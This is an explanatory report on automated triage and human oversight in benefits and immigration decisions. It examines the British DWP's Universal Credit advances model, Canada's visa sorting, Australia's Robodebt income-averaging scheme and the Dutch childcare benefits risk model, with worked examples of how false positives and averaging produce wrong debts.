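# Lessons from automated triage in immigration and benefits administration

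## What is automated triage, and where can a person check it?

Automated triage is the use of software to sort applications or claims into groups that an agency handles differently. One group may get fast approval, another an ordinary review by an official, and another a fraud investigation. Immigration departments sort visa applications this way, and benefits agencies sort claims for unemployment, housing or childcare support. Some of the software only assigns files to officials, while some approves applications, stops payments or issues debts.

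Governments usually promise that a person will make or check the decision. In November 2026, the British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model to select claims for staff to review under Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department again promised that staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). How much such a promise protects people depends on where in the process a person is involved and whether that person can change the result.

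### Why agencies sort cases

The first reason for automated triage is the volume of applications. In the financial year 2024–25 the DWP paid 1.4 million Universal Credit advances, worth £0.8 billion. An advance is an early payment to someone who cannot wait for the first regular one, so a slow check defeats its purpose. The department used to require every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. It now scores requests with a model and sends the riskiest to staff, according to its public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), similarly says it uses software to sort visitor visa applications because their number keeps rising and picking out routine files leaves officers more time for complicated ones.

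Agencies also want to find fraud without checking everyone. In *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same British model, the DWP calculated that staff confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often in requests the model had flagged as in a random sample. Another aim is consistency, since a formula gives the same answer each time, while two officials can read the same file differently. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), guidance from the office that handles complaints about Australian federal agencies, lists consistency among the benefits of a well-designed system.

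The savings from automated triage can be modest. The DWP wrote in a letter that the advances model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff refused. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quoted the letter but could not establish what the tool had cost to build and run. The department credits its wider controls with indirectly preventing far more fraud. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) finds remarkably little published evidence that scoring people for risk works, and calls for a ban on it in policing, migration and social security. The better argument for the advances model is probably that it spares most honest claimants an appointment.

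### One claim, from submission to appeal

Suppose a cleaner called Rosa loses one of her two jobs and applies online for a monthly top-up to her wages. The agency's software first applies fixed rules that people wrote in advance, often straight from the legislation. For example, a claim fails if the claimant's savings exceed the legal limit. Anyone who has the rule can work out the result by hand. Rosa's savings are below the limit.

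The next step is data matching, in which the software compares what Rosa declared with records held elsewhere. The tax office's file shows wages from two employers, and her form shows one. The agency now knows only that the two records differ. Here the tax record is out of date, but in other cases it may cover a different period or belong to someone else. The Ombudsman's guide classes matching as automated fact-finding that can influence later decisions. A wrong "fact" from matching will look like evidence to anyone who opens the file later.

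Finally, a model trained on past cases gives the claim a risk score, a number or label for how likely it is to be wrong, fraudulent or complex. Developers build the model by feeding old claims and their outcomes into a machine-learning program, which finds the characteristics associated with fraud or error. Immigration departments can train on approvals instead. In *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, IRCC describes a tool that scans previously reviewed files to estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar one. Models trained on officials' past decisions reproduce the patterns in those decisions, including mistakes.

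Rosa's claim scores 81 out of 100, above the agency's threshold of 70, so the software flags it and recommends refusal. She has told the truth, so the flag is a false positive, meaning that the software has marked a case as a problem when nothing is wrong with it. False positives are common where fraud is rare, even if the model is good. The DWP put benefit fraud at 2.2% in a written answer of October 2026 (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). If, for illustration, that were the share of claims that are fraudulent, 10,000 claims would include 220 fraudulent and 9,780 honest ones. A model that caught 80% of the frauds and wrongly flagged only 5% of the honest claims would flag 176 frauds and 489 honest claims, so nearly three in four flagged claimants would have done nothing wrong.

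The agency now pauses Rosa's payment and passes her file to a caseworker. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows the same sequence for British claims. The caseworker asks Rosa for bank statements and a letter from her former employer. That request moves the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence, from the agency to Rosa. If the caseworker accepts her papers and pays her, that is an override, a reviewer's decision to depart from the software's recommendation. If her former employer never replies and the caseworker refuses to pay, Rosa has received an adverse decision, which she can appeal. The term also covers debts, penalties and stopped payments.

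The Guardian's diagram also shows the outcome of the review going back into the model. If the caseworker wrongly refuses Rosa and she gives up, her file becomes an example of correctly spotted fraud. The DWP's measure of accuracy has the same weakness, because the department counts a flag as correct when an employee then refuses the payment.

### Selecting a case and deciding it

In Rosa's case, software selected the claim and a caseworker decided it. Governments rely heavily on that difference. The DWP told Parliament in its October 2026 answer that it does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Its advances model does refer requests to an employee, who may refuse payment on suspicion of fraud. Both statements can be true if the employee's review does not count as an investigation, though a claimant waiting for money may see little difference between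 the two.

The line also determines which safeguards apply. Canada requires an algorithmic impact assessment for tools that make or recommend decisions, but not for tools that only sort. The assessment is a questionnaire in which an agency rates the risks of an automated system and lists its safeguards. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists both kinds of tool. The study-permit tool only assigns files to officers, the visitor-visa tool approves the eligibility part of routine applications, and the system for electronic travel authorizations approves some applications from start to finish.

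Selection can shape the outcome even where a person makes the final decision. Delay is the mildest effect, and in the British case it was small. Half of the flagged advances that staff approved reached the claimant within a day of the request, while half of those that no fraud control had picked out arrived the same day. The median for flagged advances covers only approved requests and does not show how long the slowest cases took. Demands for proof do more damage. If software puts an applicant in a group that must provide six documents, someone who can find only five will be refused, even though the official may have judged the file correctly. The harm from suspicion is harder to measure. Amnesty International lists psychological distress, stigma and debt among the harms to people whom agencies single out, and objects that agencies pick them because they resemble a group, not because of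 anything they did.

Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) explains how automated steps can rule out outcomes before any official is involved. European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, which draws attention to the final step rather than these earlier ones. Reviewing the article for Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt added that this sorting happens in largely invisible back-end systems, so the people it affects may lose the chance to contest it.

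An agency can reduce the influence of automated selection on the final decision. The DWP hides the risk score from the employee who reviews an advance, does not tell the employee that the model made the referral, and mixes in randomly chosen low-risk requests. The campaign group Foxglove investigated a DWP fraud algorithm for three years and reported in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that the score did not appear to influence caseworkers' conclusions. Foxglove had hoped to sue over the algorithm, so its finding is fairly good evidence that the blinding works.

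Blinding the reviewer doesn't change who gets reviewed. In 2024–25 the advances model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, yet staff refused flagged requests from the two groups at about the same rate. Honest foreign claimants therefore faced the extra check more than twice as often as honest British ones. The DWP judged it reasonable to keep using the model and committed to retraining it. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain after Brexit, closed its own inquiry in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). It was satisfied with the safeguards and had been assured that nationality is not an input. A model can still produce such a gap without using nationality if the two groups differ in other characteristics that it does use.

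### Four places for a check

A person can intervene when an agency approves the rules, while a case is pending, when the agency samples finished cases, and on appeal.

Approving the rules before they are used covers every case at once. At IRCC, lawyers check proposed rules against the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, policy staff and migration officers compare them with government practice and the programme's needs, and data analysts verify that they group applications sensibly. These reviewers can remove an unlawful criterion or a bad formula before it harms anyone. They can also notice where a law allows for judgement. The Ombudsman's guide cites wording such as "may" or "fit and proper person", which a fixed rule cannot apply with discretion.

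Advisers cannot foresee the facts of Rosa's second job, and their approval becomes outdated. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on software that had cancelled income support without regard to job seekers' circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* classed this as a case in which the law changed but the system was not updated. Advisers also need the power to require changes. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not alter how the regulator applied it, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

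When a government promises a human in charge, most people picture an official checking each case before the decision takes effect. The EDPS considers this the most consequential moment for a check because the official can still prevent the harm. At this point, a caseworker could phone Rosa's old employer and find that the tax record was out of date. The check amounts to human review only if the official has the authority, information and time to reach a different result from the software. If any of these is missing, it is a nominal review. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority, quotes guidelines by European regulators that make a similar distinction. Under those guidelines, an organisation that routinely applies automatic profiles, with no person actually influencing the result, is still deciding by machine alone. Even an official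 with enough authority, information and time may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving due weight to evidence against it.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns these conditions into working arrangements, such as a cap on cases per shift, a job description that states the power to override, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The EDPS also asks agencies to record every override. Few overrides may mean that the software is right or that nobody is really checking it, while the EDPS sees frequent overrides as a sign that the system should not be in use. A caseworker who sees one file at a time will not notice if the software flags foreigners twice as often as other people, and will never see the cases it cleared.

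Those patterns show up in a sample of finished cases if the sample includes both approvals and refusals. The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10% of decision logs. The DWP found its nationality gap by analysing a year of scored requests together, which no single reviewer could have done. Sampling can easily miss rare faults. If an error affects one case in 1,000, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of missing it. Sampling also comes too late for the people in the sample, unless the agency goes back and corrects their cases.

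An appeal puts the case before someone new, with evidence that the caseworker may never have had. It is the only one of these checks that the affected person can start, so it catches only the errors that people notice and have the means to contest. Wrongful approvals are never appealed, and an appeal often doesn't examine how the case was selected. The DWP lets claimants appeal against a refused advance but has no separate route for challenging the model's part in the refusal. The immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media, for *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that applicants in Canada have no formal way to challenge an internal triage label and that the records they can obtain carry no simple note of whether software sorted the file. A successful appeal also corrects only one decision, and the rule stays in place for the next claimant unless the ruling prompts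 the agency to re-examine it.

The three main cases differ in the stage at which an official was involved. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits system have ended in their old form, while the Canadian system continues. IRCC began by sorting visitor-visa applications from China and India and extended this to applications from all other countries in January 2022, according to its briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*.

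| Country and system | Years | What the software did | Where the person stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Robodebt | 2015–2020 | Matched benefit records with tax data and calculated debts | Mostly absent before the debt notice; available if the recipient disputed it |
| Netherlands, childcare benefits | 2012–2018 | Scored claims for risk | Caseworkers reviewed claims with high scores |
| Canada, visitor visas | 2018 to the present | Sorts applications and approves the eligibility of routine ones | An officer makes the final decision, and only an officer can refuse |

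## How did Robodebt come to issue debts without a person checking them?

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government calculated benefit debts from tax records and demanded the money back, usually before any official had looked at the case. It ran from 2015 until November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which operated the country's Centrelink benefits offices, could issue debts without a manual check because it had begun to accept an annual earnings figure from the tax office as enough proof of a debt, unless the recipient produced better evidence.

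Elea Wurth, a partner at the consultancy Deloitte, studied the Robodebt software for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023. She found that it was a "relatively basic" system that used no artificial intelligence and could not learn from its mistakes, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023).

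### What officers did before 2015

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years. Each year it found about 300,000 differences between the wages employers reported and the wages recipients declared. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), describes how the department ranked these differences by risk and gave the top 20,000 or so to compliance officers. The department didn't pursue the rest because investigating them by hand cost too much.

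An officer contacted the recipient if the file did not explain the difference. If an overpayment still seemed likely, the officer sent a legal notice demanding payslips or similar papers. If those did not arrive or were not enough to settle the question, the officer used the department's statutory powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers needed those records because entitlement depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight. They raised a debt only after entering the fortnightly figures into a debt calculator. To add a 10% penalty, an officer had to judge separately whether the person had withheld information or failed to declare income without a reasonable excuse.

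Officers did sometimes average income by spreading the annual total evenly over the debt period, but the department's guidelines allowed this only when nobody could supply fortnightly figures and officers had tried "every possible means" of finding them.

### How the officers dropped out

In early 2015 Human Services proposed to review every difference it had stored since the financial year 2010–11. The first three years alone contained 866,857 possible overpayments. The government expected the budget package that included this proposal to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from these reviews. For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 reviews, roughly 39 times the previous annual number.

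The estimate of savings rested on a weak assumption. In the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes observed that a difference between two records does not necessarily mean an overpayment. Officers had already reviewed the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files for each year, and had probably recovered most of the money that could be found.

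Human Services changed the rules before it removed officers from the process. From July 2015, staff worked through 100,000 cases by hand under a new procedure. They no longer sent legal notices or asked employers for payroll records. Recipients who phoned reached an officer who could listen and explain what to do. If a recipient did not respond within 21 days, or responded incompletely, the officer averaged the annual tax figure and raised a debt. An officer therefore handled every case, but the review was nominal for people who stayed silent, because the officer had only the annual total and no longer looked for other evidence.

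In 2016 the department automated the officer's work. After a trial with about 1,000 people in July, it launched the full online system in September and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. The software sent the recipient a letter, allowed 21 days for a reply through a government website, and sent a reminder. If no reply came, it averaged the earnings, calculated the debt, added the 10% penalty and issued the notice. An unpaid debt could then go automatically to a collection agency. An officer normally saw the case only if the recipient supplied information that the software rejected, or asked for a reassessment.

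Human Services designed the process to keep recipients away from its staff. Drawing on behavioural research, it left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters and told officers to send callers back to the website. It had good reason to expect that many people would not respond, because only about 40% had made contact after the first letter in its 2015 pilot. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

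The pilot had looked encouraging in other ways. Nearly 70% of reviews ended in a debt, the average debt was A$2,546, and only 45 people appealed. But the department had used the tax figures to establish those debts, so the number of debts was not evidence that the method was right. A low rate of appeals is also poor evidence when people cannot tell how an agency calculated the amount.

The burden of proof had moved to the recipient. People had to document casual jobs from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed and others would not help. Human Services, unlike recipients, could compel employers to hand over records, but it had stopped using that power.

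Answering the letter could also produce a false debt. One complainant, whom Glenn calls Mr S, worked irregular shifts as a security guard and said he had claimed benefit only for periods without work. He went online and confirmed the annual total because it was correct. The software averaged it and produced a debt of A$3,777.43. He said that when he objected, Centrelink asked for payslips from an employer that no longer existed and would not accept bank statements instead. A reassessment reduced the debt to zero.

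### How averaging invents a debt

A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then lose the job and live on benefit, with no earnings, for the other 13. Their earnings for the year total A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight averaged over all 26 fortnights. The real income test was more complicated, but this example uses a simplified rule that ignores the first A$100 of earnings in a fortnight and withdraws 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar.

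| | Fortnights 1–13, in work | Fortnights 14–26, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit claimed | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | No benefit claimed | (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450 |

The person appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. The 10% penalty raises it to A$6,435. The person owes nothing, because they declared everything truthfully and earned nothing while on benefit.

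The example assumes that the employer reported the job as lasting the whole year. The software often averaged wages over the employment period the employer reported, so with exact dates it would have put all the wages in the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give exact dates and could enter the whole financial year instead. One woman, Ms H, left a job in November 2010 when she moved house, and said she had told Centrelink this when she claimed benefit. The tax record showed her working there all year, and the software produced a debt of A$5,874.53, which the department later reduced to zero.

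Averaging is safe only when earnings are stable, and stable earnings were rare among the people it was used on. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results for Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over a financial year, compared with about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods when they earned over A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average.

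Glenn noted that averaging could also favour recipients by moving wages out of the fortnights in which they had claimed benefits. Human Services had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low, or by how much.

### Why another pair of eyes was not enough

The Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on a person's actual fortnightly income. An average could not establish that income without other evidence that the person earned the same amount every fortnight, so using it alone to raise a debt was unlawful. An official who checked the example above under the department's rule would have confirmed that A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000 and approved the A$5,850. Staff did much the same by hand in 2015.

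Asking for a review did not always correct the error. Ms D, who had worked casually for three employers, requested a reassessment online because she suspected that Centrelink had averaged her income. She said she received a text message at 2 a.m. the next day saying the original decision stood. She then handed in her payslips, and a specialist who used her actual earnings cut the debt from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21. Ms H sent in bank statements and an employment contract, but a compliance officer still decided, wrongly, that she had worked at the firm all year. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the firm, she was told that doing so was her own job.

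In six of the complaints that Glenn investigated, reassessment eventually reduced the debt by at least 79%, and in two cases to nothing. People with badly wrong debts are more likely to complain, so these cases can't establish the scheme's overall error rate. They do show that officers could correct a debt once they had evidence about individual fortnights and were willing to use it.

### The legal advice

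Officials had identified the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A policy adviser there added that debts calculated that way might be wrong. In February 2015 Human Services told ministers in a memo that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the memo and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

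By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It said that no legislation was needed and that the way the department assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) traces part of this to Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official. He knew automatic averaging would be central to the scheme, but told two Social Services officials that it would not be involved. The commission found that he deliberately misled them and that this was serious corrupt conduct.

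The two inquiries disagree about what people believed at the time. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* contains Holmes's conclusion that nobody closely involved could credibly have thought legislation was no longer needed. The anti-corruption commission thought it possible that colleagues had persuaded Withnell it was no longer needed, and did not find that he meant to mislead Cabinet's budget committee. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said that the anti-corruption commission's report cleared him of misleading Cabinet and supported his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. Officers had used averaging as a last resort before 2015, but Robodebt used it automatically whenever a recipient did not supply better information.

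Cabinet had the best chance to stop the scheme, but the document ministers relied on when they gave final approval did not mention the part of the scheme that lawyers had objected to.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

By the end of 2016, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably false debts, some of whom had first learned of the debts from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister in December to explain the effects of averaging. The Ombudsman opened an investigation, and Glenn published the results in April 2017.

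He criticised the letters, the website and the lack of help for recipients, and thought it unfair to make people find old payroll records that the department could itself demand. But he was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS". A debt calculated by averaging annual income can meet that standard and still be wrong, because the annual total doesn't show what a person earned in any particular fortnight.

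Glenn also rejected the common claim that the system had a 20% error rate. About one in five people who received a letter turned out to owe nothing after giving an explanation, and he pointed out that the manual process had produced a similar share. But before 2015 officers had usually obtained a person's actual earnings figures before recording a debt, while the online system recorded one whenever a person did not reply. Many of the other four in five could therefore have had false debts too.

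Officials had withheld information from the Ombudsman. Social Services first sent a new internal legal opinion but left out the 2014 advice. The new opinion supported averaging "as a last resort" and cited no statute or case for it. When the Ombudsman's office asked for earlier advice, Social Services supplied it but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading or attempting to mislead the Ombudsman in both replies.

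The Ombudsman had the contradictory advice before publication but chose not to question the scheme's legality in the report. Ministers then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The investigation led to changes such as a helpline number in the letters, registered post, and an end to automatic penalties for people who replied. These made the department's demands easier to answer, but the demands still had no legal basis. In a follow-up, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on its recommendations. Human Services had persuaded the office to leave legality out of that report as well.

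### The tribunal rulings

Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Few were in a good position to appeal, because the debt notices did not explain the calculation. Several recipients appealed and won, and tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt existed.

Human Services disagreed with these rulings. It could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level through Social Services, and the law required the government to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions when it applied policy. The Royal Commission found that the department neither appealed nor changed its method. It corrected the debt of the person who had won, using other evidence if the tribunal told it to, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions, which made the pattern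 easy to miss.

One ruling in 2018 prompted Social Services to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. That August, the firm advised in a draft that the government could not use averaged tax data to determine someone's entitlement. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

### How the courts ended it

A Federal Court ruling, unlike a tribunal decision, would be public, and the government could not treat it as applying to only one case. When a recipient named Masterton sued in 2019, the government's own lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish her debt. Human Services recalculated the debt to zero, hoping the case would end before a judge ruled on the method. At the lawyers' suggestion, it also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September he advised that averaged data could not support a debt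 without further evidence of steady earnings over the relevant dates.

By then Deanna Amato had brought a second case. Much as in the worked example above, she had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit only for the second half. The department had averaged her wages over both halves. The government settled and accepted a court declaration that a decision-maker could not conclude from averaged tax data that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement was formalised, the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averaged data alone.

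Recipients launched a class action the same day. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. That figure presumably includes people who had received a demand but not paid it.

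Robodebt also caused harm that refunds could not undo. Recipients went into severe debt or went without food, and some died by suicide, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Ms C, who also complained to the Ombudsman, wrote to the minister in January 2017 that she had lost a job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts. Less than two weeks later, an officer recalculated her A$4,386.09 debt as A$507.55.

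### Compensation and reform by late 2026

The first class action settlement was worth A$112 million. The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence that had not been considered in the settlement, and the victims' lawyers successfully appealed. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.7 billion the original budget package was supposed to save. In September ministers announced a law to exempt the compensation from tax and benefit income tests, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that claimants should receive the money before the end of the year.

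No official faces prosecution as a result of the anti-corruption inquiry. The Royal Commission had referred six people. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* records findings of serious corruption against two of them, Withnell and Wilson, and none against the other four. Both had made important admissions to the commission, but a criminal court could not use them, and the remaining evidence was too weak to refer either case to prosecutors.

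Most of the reforms proposed by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would repair the checks that had failed. The commission recommended that departments attach legal advice to budget proposals when the advice concerns the need for new legislation, that agency heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level rulings. For automated decisions, it asked the government to consider a single legal framework and a body with power to audit the systems. People would have a clear route to a review and a plain explanation of how the process works, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms.

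None of the 57 recommendations requires an official to check every automated decision, which is reasonable because such checks would have achieved little under the averaging rule. Publishing the rule before launch would probably have helped more, since outsiders spotted the flaw within months of the full rollout. But the government kept the system running for almost three years after outsiders had explained the flaw, so someone with the power to stop the system must also act on what experts find.

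The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and rejected a further proposal to open Cabinet documents to freedom of information requests. The anti-corruption commission reports that the changes to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman are in place. For automated decisions, the government committed only to considering a legal framework and an auditing agency, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

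No such framework existed yet in September 2026. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would create one. It would require public disclosure of automated systems, give people a right to review, and make human oversight, with the power to override, compulsory in high-risk decisions. Chaney is an independent, and bills from outside the government rarely become law without the government's support.

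Her main example was a tool that sets funding for older people's care at home. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, she told parliament that for most of a year assessors could not override the tool's result, even when they believed it was wrong. After complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and pressure from the Senate, the government agreed to allow corrections, but only to results that are "clearly incorrect".

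## Why did Dutch caseworkers not stop the childcare benefits scandal?

The Dutch tax office kept officials involved in its decisions, whereas Robodebt removed them from most. Yet for about a decade the tax office stopped families' childcare benefit or reclaimed all of it over small errors, and it treated many of the parents as fraudsters. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Caseworkers did not stop it mainly because the largest debts came from a repayment rule that they had no power to soften, and which the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Software unfairly influenced whom they checked, but it did not set the size of the debts.

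Childcare benefit pays part of the cost of registered childcare. Parents estimate their income, and the tax office's benefits department pays a monthly advance, then calculates the final amount after the year ends. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the benefit covers up to 96% of costs for low-income families and 33.3% for high-income families. Parents pay the rest, called the personal contribution.

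### What the software did and what the law did

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee, is the best-known account of the scandal. The committee investigated how the government treated parents once someone suspected them or found an error. Risk profiles and blacklists were outside its remit, although people often blame the scandal on an algorithm.

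| Part of the scandal | What it did | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | Scored applications so that caseworkers could check the riskiest | Late payments and demands for documents, more often for parents who were not Dutch |
| FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening) | Stored suspicions that different divisions of the tax office had recorded | Suspicion that could follow a person for years |
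| Group investigations | Stopped the benefit of all parents who used a suspected childcare provider | Loss of income before anyone had examined the family's own case |
| All-or-nothing rule | Reclaimed a whole year's benefit because of one error | Debts that could reach tens of thousands of euros |

The model and the FSV database were software, but officials chose to use group investigations and the all-or-nothing rule, and they could have made the same choices with paper files.

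### What the caseworker knew

The department began using the risk classification model in 2013. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains how it worked. The department trained the model on past applications that it considered correct or incorrect. The resulting scorecard assigned points to each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. The points added up to a risk score between 0 and 1.

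The model was probably less autonomous than Amnesty International suggests when it describes an algorithm that learned independently and changed its own workings. The department retrained the model from time to time with new examples, and the authority obtained eight scorecards from between March 2016 and April 2019.

Most applications were processed without anyone looking at them. The software calculated the benefit and made the draft decisions formal once a month. Before each monthly run, caseworkers received the 100 applications with the highest scores. The department also said it checked nearly every application that scored above 0.8 and then added those with the next highest scores. If 100 was the usual monthly number, the model sent caseworkers only about 1,200 applications a year. At that rate, its selections could not account for most of the scandal, in which the tax office accused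 at least 25,000 people of malice or gross negligence.

The caseworker who opened one of these files did not know why the model had selected it, as the tax office confirmed to the authority in writing. The caseworker also could not see which indicators had raised the score.

Dutch caseworkers seem to have known that the system had picked an application but not why, so they had grounds for suspicion but no specific reason they could check. The DWP's staff, by contrast, are not told that a model made the referral. An official who knows that an application was flagged because of a long journey to the childcare provider can ask about it, and drop the matter if the parent works nearby. Without that information, the official has to look for anything that might be wrong.

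Caseworkers had some discretion at this stage. They could check the data without contacting the parent, phone the parent, write to ask for documents, or invite the parent to a service desk. The department usually asked for documents and withheld the new payment in the meantime. If the caseworker approved all or part of the application, the department released the money along with any arrears. Caseworkers could therefore override the model, but they lacked some of the information needed for human review.

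Parents bore the burden of proof. They needed documents including a signed contract with the provider, records of the hours and evidence that they had paid the personal contribution. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked which document was missing often received no answer. The law required the department to give parents a second opportunity to supply their documents, but the department did not do this for all parents until 2020, after press coverage and repeated questions from the National Ombudsman.

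Because an employee assessed the selected applications by hand, the authority did not test the model against the European restriction on fully automated decisions, even though the employee did not know why those applications had been selected.

### Nationality in the model

From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The tax office said it had used the indicator since 2013, but it had not documented the earlier training. Not being Dutch raised the score, though the department's director said this alone could not make it high.

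Nationality is relevant to entitlement because foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, but the indicator did not measure lawful residence. A Polish parent registered with a Dutch municipality was as entitled to the benefit as a Dutch parent but still received a higher score. The department could have predicted entitlement more accurately by combining nationality with registration or residence status. The authority therefore found that the indicator was unnecessary, and so unlawful, and that it discriminated by nationality.

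Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found two other violations. The tax office had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens although it did not need them, and in January 2020 it still held them for 110,000 people. Officials had also used nationality when they looked for organised fraud. In one case, after a tip about 120 to 150 people with false tax deductions linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, the department pulled the records of all 6,047 childcare benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Its own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse.

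No caseworker could have noticed the indicator's effect from individual files. The department eventually dropped it because a round of training showed that it no longer helped predict errors, not because anyone had objected. The tax office had also misinformed the authority, writing in July 2017 that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the department's director conceded that this was wrong or incomplete.

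Amnesty International goes further than the authority and calls the model racial profiling. The authority found too little evidence that the tax office meant to distinguish people by race or ethnicity, or could have foreseen that it would. They disagree partly about definitions, because Amnesty International treats nationality as part of ethnicity. Amnesty International is right to reject the government's defence that an indicator for Dutch citizenship is not an indicator for nationality. But the model counted Dutch people with a second nationality as Dutch, so it cannot explain extra checks on them. The cabinet acknowledged in 2021 that people with dual nationality had been more likely to be investigated. If so, the cause was presumably the searches that officials ran themselves.

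The authority fined the finance minister, who is legally responsible for the tax office, €2.75 million for these violations (Computable). In a letter to parliament, the junior finance minister confirmed that the government had accepted the authority's conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

### How a small error became a large debt

The all-or-nothing rule did far more financial damage than a delayed payment. Suppose a low-income family's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The benefit covers 96% of this, or €9,600, and the family should pay the remaining €400 but pays only €300. A proportionate rule would base the benefit on the €9,900 the provider received, which would reduce it to €9,504, and the family would have to repay €96. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family would have to repay the full €9,600, although the money had already gone to the provider.

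A high-income family with the same bill and the same €100 shortfall would have owed €3,330, because it had received less benefit. The rule therefore harmed poor families most, whatever the software did. A missing signature could have the same result as a missing payment.

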